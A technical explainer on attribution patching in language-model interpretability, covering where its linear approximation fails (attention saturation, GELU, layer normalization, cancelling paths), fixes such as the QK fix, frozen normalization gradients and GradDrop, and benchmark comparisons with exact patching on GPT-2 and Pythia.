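### What the correction leaves linear

The QK fix computes the change in attention weights exactly. With the values held fixed, the head's output is linear in those weights, so the gradient introduces no error at that step. But the estimate still treats everything after the head's output as linear, including layer normalization, later attention heads, later MLPs and, if the metric is a log probability, the final softmax.

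A saturated head later in the model can therefore still hide an earlier component. In the IOI circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 influence the queries of the name movers. If a name mover's attention were saturated on the clean prompt, almost no gradient would pass back through its query to those earlier heads. Recomputing an earlier head's softmax would not help, since the saturated softmax is in the name mover. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that local fixes like this one are incomplete because most of the error arises downstream.

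Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, provide some evidence about the size of the remaining error. They calculated the exact change in an attention layer's output and used a gradient only for the rest of the model. They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which encodes position by rotating its queries and keys. Their edits rotated the stored keys as if the tokens had moved by 16 or 128 positions. They compared the predicted changes in the logit difference between two answers with the actual changes.

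The predictions had the right sign in 95% to 97% of cases, but the average error was between 49% and 64% of the average size of the effect, depending on the task. Since the attention calculation was exact, this error came from treating the rest of the model as linear. The edits were made in three layers, including the first, where the approximation covers almost the whole model. These edits also differ from swapping in a key from a matched prompt, so the percentages don't apply directly to the QK fix.

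The same authors got much smaller errors when they did swap in keys from a matched prompt. They gave the model lists of eight records, each assigning the label A or B to a numbered entity, and asked for one entity's label. At layer 21, the average error in the logit difference was 0.006 when they replaced only a record's keys and 0.002 when they replaced only its values.

Replacing the keys and values together caused a different problem, because the QK fix assumes that the values stay the same. A change in attention matters more if the value at that position also changes. Suppose patching a key raises an attention weight from 0.1 to 0.9, and patching the value raises what that position adds to the metric, per unit of attention, from 1 to 3. If the other positions add nothing, patching the key alone raises the metric by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and patching the value alone raises it by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.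 Patching both raises it from 0.1 to 2.7, a change of 2.6. The separate effects add up to only 1.0, and the missing 1.6 is the change in weight times the change in value, 0.8 × 2.

In the experiment with the records, adding the separate estimates for keys and values gave an average error of 0.082, slightly more than the 0.080 from predicting no effect. When Huang and colleagues included the interaction between keys and values, the error fell to 0.004. Interactions like this matter only when a researcher wants the effect of changing both components together.

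### The same problem in MLPs

MLP neurons also have flat regions. Many language models use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. Patching whole neurons after the nonlinearity already avoids this problem.

Edges into a neuron are different. The standard edge estimate starts with the change in an earlier component and uses a gradient to carry it through the neuron. If the neuron is saturated on the clean prompt, the gradient can miss a large effect. Kramár and colleagues therefore use a linear approximation only as far as the neuron's input $z$, and then apply its nonlinear function $f$ exactly:

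$$\big(f(z^{\text{clean}} + \Delta z) - f(z^{\text{clean}})\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f}$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the estimated change in the neuron's input caused by the earlier component. Suppose the input is −3 on the clean prompt and the earlier component raises it by 4. GELU's output goes from about −0.004 to 0.841, an increase of 0.845. Its slope at −3 is about −0.012, so the linear approximation predicts a decrease of 0.048. The sign is wrong because GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises.

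If every neuron is its own component, this correction needs no additional multiplications. It takes much more computation if a whole MLP layer is one component, because each incoming edge then requires recomputing all the neurons in the layer. Such edges are a small minority, though, since for each one there are about 3H edges into attention queries, keys and values, where H is the number of heads per layer.

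For neurons, much of the error that a better approximation could remove seems to come from the local nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang added a second-order term to the estimates to account for curvature. This reduced the error by 56% to 67% when they patched neurons before the nonlinearity, but by only 2% to 7% when they patched them after it. They attribute the smaller reduction to the metric being nearly linear in a neuron's output.

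## Layer normalization and large patches

The QK fix corrects one nonlinearity, right after the patched query or key. Layer normalization is harder to avoid because it acts on the residual stream before every attention block, every MLP block and the unembedding. Its only nonlinear step is dividing by the standard deviation, so the gradient approximation is exact for the other steps. The division causes little error when the patch is small compared with the residual stream, but it can cause a large error when the patch replaces the whole stream.

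### What the derivative removes

Apart from the linear steps and a constant factor, normalization divides a vector $v$ by its length $|v|$. The result has the same direction and length 1, so every vector ends up on a sphere. Now add a small change $\delta$ and split it into a part parallel to $v$ and a part $\delta_\perp$ at right angles to it. To first order, the output changes by

$$\frac{v+\delta}{|v+\delta|} - \frac{v}{|v|} \approx \frac{\delta_\perp}{|v|}$$

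The parallel part disappears because it only changes the length of $v$, and the division undoes that. The orthogonal part barely changes the length, so it is divided by $|v|$ as if $|v|$ were constant. Nanda derives both facts from the derivative of the length.

Both are correct for small changes, but the linear estimate becomes inaccurate when a patch makes large parallel and orthogonal changes at once. Let the clean vector be (1, 0) and the noise vector (0.8, 0.6), which also has length 1. If only the first entry fell from 1 to 0.8, normalization would restore it to 1. But the second entry's rise to 0.6 keeps the length at 1, so normalization changes nothing and the true output is (0.8, 0.6). The linear estimate is (1, 0.6), because it adds the noise vector's orthogonal component without reducing the clean component.

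Suppose the metric is twice the first normalized entry minus the second. The patch lowers it from 2 to 1, an exact effect of −1, but the AtP estimate is −0.6. If the metric were twice the first normalized entry alone, the exact effect would be −0.4 and the AtP estimate would be zero, a false negative.

The error depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors. When they have equal length, the estimated output differs from the true output by $1-\cos\theta$. This error is about 0.015 at 10 degrees, 0.5 at 60 and 1 at 90.

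### One head and the whole stream

A single head usually changes only a small part of the stream. Suppose its patch difference is a tenth as long as the stream and orthogonal to it, moving the stream from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1). The estimated output is (1, 0.1), and the true output is about (0.995, 0.0995). The error is about 0.005, a twentieth of the change, and it shrinks with the square of the patch's size.

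Assuming that the patch is nearly orthogonal to the residual stream is reasonable in a space with many dimensions. In GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04. Nanda argues that most of the stream's content is unrelated to the behaviour under study, so a head's patch difference should be close to orthogonal to the stream unless the two are strongly correlated. Zhang and Wang likewise treat layer normalization as linear in its normal operating range.

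When we patch the whole residual stream, however, the patch difference can't be orthogonal to the clean stream if the clean and noise streams have equal length, because a straight line from one point on a sphere to another points partly inward. In the example above, the cosine between the patch difference and the clean vector is −0.32, about nine times the typical size for random directions.

Nanda expected residual-stream patches near the last layer to work almost perfectly, since the logit difference is nearly linear there. But the final normalization prevented this, and the residual-stream estimates on GPT-2 Small were poor. Whether a patch is large depends on how much else is in the stream, so the output of an early layer can also be a large patch.

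### Holding the normalization factor constant

To fix this, Nanda proposes treating the normalization factor as a constant during the backward pass. The forward pass still computes it normally, so the clean activations and the metric stay the same. The gradient changes, so the estimate now uses the whole patch difference, including the part parallel to the clean activation, divided by the clean length. This takes no extra computation. In the example, the estimated output becomes (0.8, 0.6), which matches the true output exactly.

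In an appendix to *AtP*, Kramár and colleagues compare the ordinary and frozen gradients on a toy model that does nothing except compute $n/|n|$. They place the clean vector at (1, 0) and the noise vector at $(x, y)$. The true output is $(x, y)$ divided by its length. The ordinary estimate is $(1, y)$, because the derivative drops the parallel change, and the frozen estimate is $(x, y)$. The errors, measured as distances from the true output, are

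$$\epsilon_{\text{AtP}} = \sqrt{2 + y^2 - \frac{2(x+y^2)}{\sqrt{x^2+y^2}}} \qquad\qquad \epsilon_{\text{frozen}} = \left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2} - 1\right|$$

The frozen error is just the difference in length between the two vectors. It doesn't depend on the angle at all.

| Noise vector | Length | Angle from clean | Ordinary error | Frozen error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 6° | 0.01 | 0.09 |
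| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 37° | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 90° | 1 | 0 |
| (1.1, 2) | 2.28 | 61° | 1.24 | 1.28 |

Freezing makes the estimate much worse for (0.9, 0.1). Most of that patch is parallel, so normalization undoes it, and only the ordinary gradient accounts for this. For (0, 1), the ordinary estimate is (1, 1), which still contains the entire clean vector.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that freezing helps when the two vectors have the same length, and also when the angle between them exceeds 60 degrees, unless $x$ is greater than 1. Subtracting the squared errors shows where the rule comes from:

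$$\epsilon_{\text{AtP}}^2 - \epsilon_{\text{frozen}}^2 = (1-x)(1+x-2\cos\theta)$$

Freezing helps when this is positive. With equal lengths, $x$ equals $\cos\theta$ and the right side becomes $(1-\cos\theta)^2$, which is never negative. Beyond 60 degrees, $\cos\theta$ is below one half, so both factors are positive for any $x$ between 0 and 1. If $x$ is above 1, the first factor is negative, as in the last row of the table, but beyond 60 degrees this requires a noise vector more than twice as long as the clean one. The rule also leaves out an exception for a very long vector pointing backwards. At (−4, 0), the ordinary error is 2 and the frozen error is 3.

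Kramár and colleagues expect freezing to be unhelpful for almost all the components they studied, which have small patches, but probably helpful for residual streams. They did not test either prediction on a real model.

The condition on length seems realistic for residual streams. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), Heimersheim notes that the stream's standard deviation varies little between forward passes, except at the first token of a prompt and at start-of-text or end-of-text markers. Matched prompts usually share those tokens, so the exceptions should rarely matter.

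Another option is to compute the gradient halfway between the clean and noise vectors. When the two have equal length, the patch difference is orthogonal to their midpoint, so the derivative removes none of it. The derivative also divides by the midpoint's length, which is shorter than either vector's, so the estimate is too large. For (0.8, 0.6) it overstates the change by 5%, an error of 0.03 compared with 0.2 for the ordinary gradient. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a matching result for whole-state patches in language models, where estimates from midpoint gradients came close to the true effects at the readout. But the midpoint does not occur in either run, so each patched location needs its own forward and backward pass.

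### The freeze in practice

A frozen gradient is a good approximation only if the model doesn't use normalization to compute something. Nanda notes this caveat but leaves open how often models use normalization this way.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removed a head's contribution, held all later components at their original outputs, and let only the normalization factor change. The model recovered a significant part of the logit difference, because removing the head had reduced the norm of the residual stream and normalization therefore scaled up everything that remained. A gradient computed with the normalization factor held fixed omits this rescaling, which is part of the exact patch effect.

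Whether to leave it out depends on what you want to measure. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* uses the freeze to measure what a component contributes before the rescaling compensates for its loss. It combines the freeze with its adjusted softmax gradient and a correction for products of two activations. The authors then removed each of these three changes in turn and scored how well the method identified the input words that mattered to a prediction.

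Dropping the freeze usually made the results worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one of the two scores fell from 0.69 to 0.36 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. But for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the same score rose on five of six data sets and did not change on the sixth. These scores measure the effect of removing many words together, so they don't show whether freezing brings the estimate for one component closer to its exact patch effect.

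*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared its estimates with exact patching and found that they improved on attribution patching, most of all for residual streams and MLP outputs. The direction of this result fits the toy analysis. But the method also holds attention weights and parts of the activation functions constant, so the improvement may have come from those changes.

Freezing the normalization factor also saves computation when estimating edges between individual neurons. The path from one neuron to another then depends on the prompt only through a scaling number and the slope of the activation function. Kramár and colleagues point out that a researcher can multiply the weight matrices together once and reuse the result at every token. Each edge then takes one multiplication per token instead of one for every dimension of the residual stream. However, the combined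 matrices can take up far more memory than the MLP weights.

### GPT-2 without layer normalization

If normalization is the main reason that attribution patching fails on residual streams, a model without it should give much better estimates. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from all four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters).

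They replaced each standard deviation with a fixed average, which makes the operation linear. Replacing them all at once damages the model irreparably, as Heimersheim had found earlier, so they removed one normalization at a time and trained the model further after each removal. They started with the normalizations before the MLPs and ended with the one before the unembedding. They also added a loss term to keep the residual stream's standard deviation similar across positions.

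The finished models predict text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered set of general text, GPT-2 Small's loss rose from 2.79 to 2.88, and GPT-2 XL's rose from 2.37 to 2.40. As a control, Baroni and colleagues gave copies of the original models the same amount of further training but left their normalization in place.

For attribution patching, they compared three versions of GPT-2 Small: the original, the control and the model without normalization. They used 480 IOI prompts and patched the residual stream before each block by denoising. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions, then subtracted the total for the model without normalization from the total for the control. A positive difference would mean that removing normalization had reduced the error.

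The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The estimates did not improve, and the decline was small compared with the variation between layers. Baroni and colleagues had expected an improvement and concluded that the limits of attribution patching probably come from other nonlinearities.

The experiment is good evidence that errors this large can occur without normalization. Replacing a whole stream also greatly changes the inputs to later softmaxes and MLPs, which remain nonlinear. It is unclear which of them matters most. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, whole-state patches kept 90% of their effect when the attention weights were frozen, which suggests that the effect did not come mainly from changes in attention in that setting.

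Normalization may still cause error in an ordinary GPT-2. Errors from different nonlinearities can have opposite signs, so removing one source need not reduce the total. The model also adapted to the loss of normalization. In GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600 with normalization, but stays between about 300 and 500 without it. Without normalization, attention and MLP blocks receive inputs whose scale can vary, which might push their nonlinearities further from the linear range and offset any gain from removing it. The control rules out further training as the explanation, but not this kind of adaptation.

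Errors in the estimate are easiest to trace to normalization in the residual stream after the last block, where the final normalization is the only nonlinear step left before the logits. Without it, the logit difference would be linear in the stream and the estimate would be exact. Baroni and colleagues patched the stream before each block, so at least one attention block and one MLP always came after the patch. Their average therefore can't show how much error normalization causes at the end of the model.

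They also didn't test freezing the factor in the backward pass. They changed the model itself, which changed the exact effects as well as the estimates. Freezing the factor in the backward pass of an ordinary GPT-2 leaves the exact effects unchanged and could still bring the estimates closer to them.

Another measurement in the same study shows that normalization can matter even for single heads. Direct logit attribution estimates how much a head adds to a token's logit, excluding effects that pass through later components. It multiplies the head's output by the unembedding and keeps the final normalization factor fixed, so it makes the same approximation as the freeze. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the exact change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream.

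In the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. The error was 58% in the control and zero in the model without normalization, as expected from the algebra.

This is evidence from a real model that freezing can cause substantial error for small patches, as the toy analysis predicts. The error is probably smaller for attribution patching with matched prompts, because subtracting a head's whole output is a larger change than swapping it for its value on a similar prompt. The measurement also used the logit of a single token, and a change in the stream's length rescales that entire logit. A 1% rescaling shifts a logit of 50 by 0.5, which may be as large as the head's own contribution, but it shifts a logit difference of 3 by only 0.03.

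Some neurons depend on normalization for nearly all of their effect. "Confidence neurons" in the last MLP raise or lower all logits by about the same amount, which on its own changes neither the probabilities nor any logit difference. But they also change the length of the residual stream, so normalization shrinks or stretches the differences between logits. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. The loss increased in the original model, but not in the model without normalization.

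A frozen gradient would miss these neurons. Suppose the final stream is (3, 4), and the metric is the first entry divided by the stream's length, or 3/5 = 0.6. If a patch changes the second entry from 4 to 0, the metric rises to 1, an exact effect of 0.4. The ordinary estimate is 0.384. The frozen estimate is zero, because the second entry affects the metric only through the length, which is held fixed.

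Which gradient to use therefore depends on the component, and the ordinary one is better suited to neurons and heads. Researchers often don't need an approximation for whole residual streams. GPT-2 XL, for example, has only 4,800 layer-and-position combinations on a 100-token prompt. Kramár and colleagues suggest exact patching may be better for such coarse components.

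## Missed effects from cancelling paths, and GradDrop

Attribution patching can miss an important component even when the linear approximation is only slightly wrong. This happens when the component raises the metric along one route through the model and lowers it along another, so its patch effect is a small difference between two large numbers. A modest error in either number can cancel most of that difference. Kramár and colleagues developed GradDrop to find such components by repeating the backward pass with one layer's gradient removed each time.

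### Direct and indirect effects

A component's output can reach the unembedding directly through the residual stream, or it can change the outputs of later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) defines the direct effect as the change in the model's output when one component takes a new value and every other component keeps its clean value. The total effect also includes the resulting changes in later components, so it equals the patch effect.

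The indirect effect is the part of a component's total effect that passes through later components. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) computes it by subtracting the direct effect from the total. To measure the direct effect, it swaps the component's output in the residual stream just before the final normalization, so the swap doesn't affect any later layer.

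By this definition, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. McGrath and colleagues instead define the indirect effect by a separate intervention, which sets the later components to their patched values and the component itself to its clean value. The two definitions give different results when the component and a later one interact. Suppose a later component copies an activation $x$, and the metric is the product of the two. If a patch raises $x$ from 1 to 2, the metric rises from 1 to 4, a total effect of 3. The direct effect is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so subtraction gives an indirect effect of 2, but the separate intervention gives 1 × 2 − 1 = 1. For a logit difference, this discrepancy arises only in the final normalization.

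Only components at the last token position can directly affect the next-token prediction. Components at earlier positions can affect it only through at least one attention head. On a 1,024-token prompt, only one in 1,024 neuron nodes can therefore have a direct effect.

Direct and indirect effects can oppose each other strongly, partly because of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found that after an ablation in the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, later layers undid about 70% of the drop in a token's logit. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) looked at the 45 components of Chinchilla with the largest direct effects on multiple-choice questions. Some, such as head 26 of layer 30, had a median total effect of zero over 1,024 prompts but a significant total effect on some of those prompts.

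### How a small error hides a component

Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, so its exact patch effect is 0.10. The direct effect passes through only the final normalization and the metric, so the gradient usually estimates it well. The indirect effect also passes through later softmaxes and MLPs. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the AtP estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01.

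The 10% error in one part has become a 90% error in the total. If $\varepsilon$ is the relative error in the indirect part, and the direct part is exact, then

$$\frac{\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}} - I}{I} = \varepsilon\,\frac{I^{\text{indirect}}}{I}$$

so the cancellation multiplies the error by nine in this example. The QK fix can't prevent this, because the error comes from later layers.

Other errors of similar size would do less harm. If the gradient understated the indirect part by 10%, the estimate would be 0.19, and verification would correct it. If it overstated the indirect part by 20%, the estimate would be −0.08, which has the wrong sign but nearly the right size, and the ranking uses absolute values. The estimate falls below 0.02 in absolute value only if the overstatement is between about 9% and 13%. The method would therefore miss this component only by coincidence, but a large model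 has billions of neuron nodes where such a coincidence can occur.

### Removing one layer's gradient at a time

GradDrop uses the same two forward passes as attribution patching, but it runs one backward pass for each of the model's $L$ layers. In the pass for layer $\ell$, it sets the gradient at that layer's output to zero, so the gradient flows past the layer along the residual stream but not back through it. Multiplying the resulting gradients by the patch differences gives an estimate $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ for every component $n$.

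Zeroing the gradient amounts to holding the layer's output at its clean value while the rest of the model responds to the patch. If the layer was carrying one side of a cancellation, the other side now shows up in the estimate. GradDrop averages the absolute values of the $L$ estimates and scales the result by $L/(L-1)$, which for one prompt pair gives

$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\right|$$

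The scaling corrects for one of the $L$ estimates always being zero, since dropping a component's own layer removes the component's entire effect. A component with a direct effect of 0.5 and no indirect effect gets 0.5 from each of the other passes, so its scaled score is exactly 0.5.

Suppose the component from the example is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model, and layer 9 carries its whole indirect effect:

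| Layer dropped | What remains | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing | 0 |
| 9 | Direct effect only | 1.00 |
| Each of the other ten | Both effects | 0.01 |

The score is (0 + 1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10, ten times the AtP estimate. It equals the exact effect only because of the numbers chosen. With 24 layers, the score would be 0.05. If AtP had correctly estimated the effect as 0.10, GradDrop would have raised the estimate to 0.18. The score is useful for deciding which components to verify, but it is a poor estimate of the effect's size.

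*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also blocks gradients, but to isolate the direct effect of one part of a model on another, since an ordinary derivative mixes direct and indirect effects.

### When dropping a layer helps

At each later layer, a change in the residual stream can pass through the layer or go around it. A path from a component to the output is therefore a choice of which later layers to pass through, and the direct effect is the path through none of them. A component with nine layers after it has $2^9 = 512$ paths. By the chain rule, the gradient is the sum of the gradients along all of them, so the estimates split in the same way:

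$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \sum_{s} \hat{I}^{\,s}(n), \qquad \hat{I}_\ell(n) = \sum_{s\,:\,\ell \notin s} \hat{I}^{\,s}(n)$$

Here $s$ is the set of layers on a path. If $\ell$ comes after the component, dropping $\ell$ removes every path through it and leaves the other paths unchanged.

GradDrop can therefore handle an indirect effect that is spread across several layers. Suppose the direct path contributes 1.00, the paths through layer 8 alone and layer 9 alone contribute −0.60 each, and the path through both layers contributes 0.21. The AtP estimate is again 0.01. Dropping either layer leaves 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40, and the score in a 12-layer model is (0.40 + 0.40 + 9 × 0.01)/11 = 0.08.

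GradDrop fails if both cancelling paths run through the same layer. Suppose a component has no direct effect, and one head in layer 9 turns its signal into an effect of +1.00 while another head in that layer turns it into −0.99. Dropping layer 9 removes both effects, and dropping any other layer leaves both in place, so the score stays at about 0.01.

GradDrop can also miss effects when layers are redundant. For example, if layers 8 and 9 each subtract whatever part of the component's signal reaches them, the direct path contributes 1.00, the path through each layer alone contributes −1.00, and the path through both contributes about +1.01, because layer 9 reverses what layer 8 subtracted. The total is 0.01. If GradDrop removes either layer, the other still cancels the signal. It would have to drop both at once to expose the direct effect.

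This possibility is the gap in Kramár and colleagues' argument that GradDrop should usually work. Let $K$ be the number of later layers that matter to the component's estimate, and let $\hat{I}^{\text{direct}}$ be its estimated direct effect. Add up how much the estimate changes when each of those layers is dropped in turn, and let $\alpha$ be this sum divided by the size of the estimated indirect effect. Then

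$$\hat{c}_{\text{GD}} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{L-1}\left|\hat{I}^{\text{direct}}\right| + \frac{L-2K-1-\alpha}{L-1}\left|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}\right|$$

In the first example, $\alpha$ is 1 and the bound is 0.098, just under the actual score. Kramár and colleagues show that $\alpha$ is at least 1 if every indirect path passes through only one later layer. For longer paths, they call a much smaller value "possible but intuitively unlikely". $\alpha$ is about 0.02 in the example with redundant layers.

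GradDrop must also not lower the scores of components that attribution patching already ranks well. Dropping a layer that doesn't matter to a component leaves its estimate unchanged, so if $K$ later layers matter in a model with $L$ layers, the score is at least $(L-K-1)/(L-1)$ times the AtP estimate. This bound is useful when $K$ is small, but it falls to zero for a component in the first layer that affects every later layer.

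To support the idea that most effects don't depend on most layers, they cite Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016). *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* found that the paths through a residual network don't depend strongly on one another, and that most of the gradient in a 110-layer network comes from paths 10 to 34 layers deep. These paths are short for that network, but much longer than the single-layer paths for which the bound on $\alpha$ holds. McGrath and colleagues give more relevant evidence from a language model, where ablating an attention layer typically affected only a few later layers.

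### False positives

GradDrop also raises the scores of components whose effects really do cancel. If a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.999, and attribution patching correctly estimates the total as 0.001, its GradDrop score in the 12-layer model is about 0.09. This is nearly the same as the score of the component with a true effect of 0.10.

Verification can separate them, but it takes one extra forward pass per prompt pair. If the budget is fixed and many such components rank near the top of the list, they would leave others unverified, and GradDrop would create false negatives of its own. Kramár and colleagues think a score is generally unlikely to rise more than threefold. In the 12-layer example, such a rise would require an estimated direct effect more than 23 times the estimated total effect.

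A high score for a component with little total effect can be useful to researchers who want to find components that contribute to the output even if later layers compensate when those components are patched. GradDrop can produce such scores because, for each layer, it includes a pass that leaves out that layer's compensation. But researchers who want only the direct effect can calculate it for every component with little computation and without GradDrop.

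### Evidence that cancellation causes the misses

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using the prompt pair about Barcelona and Beijing. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives. To check whether cancellation had caused these errors, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio above 1 means the indirect effect works against the direct one.

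For three of the most significant false negatives that GradDrop fixed, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect, but 0 among all neurons, because most are at earlier token positions and have no direct effect.

The two high ratios fit the explanation well. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 12.2 means the indirect effect cancels 92% of the direct one. Overstating the indirect effect by 9% would then bring the estimate to zero. For the neuron with a ratio of 5.35, the overstatement would have to be 23%.

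Attribution patching may have missed the neuron with no direct effect because its indirect paths cancelled one another. GradDrop can expose this too if the paths run through different layers. Kramár and colleagues did not measure the separate paths, so this explanation is a guess. They also don't report how many neurons attribution patching ranked correctly despite equally high ratios, so we can't tell how often strong cancellation leads to a miss.

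### Cost, and averaging over prompts

GradDrop reuses one stored forward pass, so it adds only $L$ backward passes for each prompt pair. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$. When GradDrop removes layer 30, the backward pass from the output down to layer 30 is the same as in ordinary attribution patching, so only the part below it has to run again. For the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL, the total is 24.5 backward passes, which take about as much compute as 49 forward passes. This adds little to the work of verifying 1,000 components, but a lot to that of checking only the top ten.

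Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found almost no benefit from GradDrop on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the neurons in a layer with and without GradDrop, measured the effects of the top-ranked neurons exactly, and kept the AtP estimates for the rest. On the IOI task, the remaining error was 1.286% of the total effect size with GradDrop and 1.292% without it. The differences were about as small on factual completion and subject-verb agreement, and GradDrop took from a third longer to twice as long.

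This is a weak test of whether GradDrop recovers missed neurons, because recovering a few would hardly change an average over the 14,336 neurons in a layer. There may also have been few missed neurons to recover, since verifying in the ordinary order already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

Kramár and colleagues don't use GradDrop for edges. It can multiply the most compute-intensive part of the calculation by $(L+1)/2$, and edge estimates already treat a component's outgoing connections separately, so opposing effects are visible without it.

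GradDrop also helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs. A misleading near-zero estimate requires an error of a particular size, and a different prompt changes both the effects and the error. If the component from the first example has estimates of 0.01, 0.15, −0.08 and 0.12 on four prompt pairs, their average absolute value is 0.09, so it keeps its place in the ranking without GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt pair; averaging would not help if the same error recurred on every prompt. They therefore recommend GradDrop together with the QK fix for single prompt pairs. For sets of prompts, they recommend the QK fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

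## Comparisons with exact patching on GPT-2 Small and Pythia

Two early studies compared AtP estimates with exact patch effects. Nanda tested one task on GPT-2 Small in 2023. In 2024, Kramár and colleagues studied larger models, measured how much compute the estimates save, and compared them with other faster alternatives to exact patching. The estimates worked well for most attention heads in both studies, and for most MLP neurons in the larger models.

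### The test on GPT-2 Small

Nanda used the IOI task with the logit difference as the metric, patched by denoising, and plotted each component's exact effect against its AtP estimate.

Nanda first tested the estimates on large activations: the residual stream at each layer and the output of each attention and MLP layer. The estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, but good for every other layer output. Nanda then tested each attention head's output, queries, keys, values and attention weights. The estimates were good for all of these and recovered the broad outline of the IOI circuit. Estimating each token position separately gave much the same result, because each head acts mainly at one source position and one destination position.

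The *Tutorials* guide to TransformerLens, the software library Nanda used, likewise summarizes the test as showing that the approximation is good for small activations, such as the outputs of individual heads, and bad for large ones, such as a residual stream.

Nanda attributes both failures to the patch being large relative to the rest of the residual stream, since the first MLP's output makes up much of the stream that early in the model.

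The first MLP may also be hard to approximate because of what it computes. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into logits. Nanda thinks the first MLP compensates by computing a second, more useful vector for each token, which later layers use instead of the original. Its output would then mostly identify the token. GPT-2 has only about 50,000 tokens, and the model never needs to handle a vector halfway between "John" and "Mary". The gradient at one name may therefore poorly predict the MLP's output at the other.

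Even for residual streams, where Nanda calls the approximation terrible, the estimates still gave a rough idea of which layers and positions mattered.

Nanda also describes a case where an inaccurate estimate might be useful. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small change their attention when a name mover stops working. Over the full step from one activation to the other, these nonlinear changes can cancel, so exact patching shows little effect. A gradient measures only the start of that step, where the changes may not cancel, so the estimate may be large, possibly with the wrong sign. It would then point researchers to a redundant head that exact patching misses.

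Nanda tested one task on a small model and judged the agreement from scatter plots. The results support using the estimates to explore a circuit, but don't establish how often the estimates miss an important component.

### Where Nanda expected the method to work

Nanda followed the test with a list of guesses about other cases, describing them as "wild speculations" with limited evidence behind them:

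| Should work well | Should work badly |
|---|---|
| Small patches, such as one head or neuron | Large patches, such as a whole residual stream |
| Components near the end of a circuit | Early components in a circuit where many layers build on one another, especially the token embeddings |
| Circuits that mainly move information between positions | Circuits that depend heavily on a few MLPs, which may be saturated |
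| Attention weights that change moderately | Crucial attention weights that start close to 0 or 1 |
| Prompts that differ in one feature | Prompts that differ in several features that interact |

The "end of a circuit" can be inside the model, because a researcher can use an internal quantity as the metric, such as one neuron's activation or a head's attention to a particular token. The estimates should then be most reliable for components shortly before that point, because fewer nonlinear steps separate them from the metric. Nanda expects this to matter in models with 100 or more layers, where tracing a behaviour from input to output may be too hard.

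More than one of these guesses can apply to the same patch. A neuron in an early layer is a small patch, but it may belong to a circuit that depends on MLPs, and many layers may follow it. The experiments on Pythia included such neurons.

### The models and prompts

Kramár and colleagues used four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They ran separate tests on attention components (each head's query, key, value and output) and on individual MLP neurons, which they patched after the nonlinearity. In both tests, they counted each component separately at each token position.

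They chose three single prompt pairs:

| Prompt pair | Clean prompt | Noise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | "City: Barcelona", then "Country:" on a new line | The same, with "Beijing" |
| IOI | "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" | The same, with "Ashley" as the giver |
| Random text | "Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer and people might erroneously" | "also think that there should be the same rules or regulations when" |

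The first two pairs should involve fairly distinct circuits, since earlier research had linked IOI mainly to attention heads, and factual recall to early MLPs and a few late heads. The random pair comes from the Pile, a large collection of text, and wasn't designed to involve a particular circuit. Its two prompts share almost nothing, so a patch changes many features at once.

Kramár and colleagues also used two larger sets of prompt pairs. They tested attention components on 120 IOI pairs built from six names, and neurons on 100 pairs that check whether the model chooses "a" or "an". In each of the 100 pairs, the clean prompt mentions an object such as a boat or a drum, the noise prompt mentions one such as an apple or an egg, and both stop just before the article. Small models did poorly on this task without help, so each prompt begins with one example of each article.

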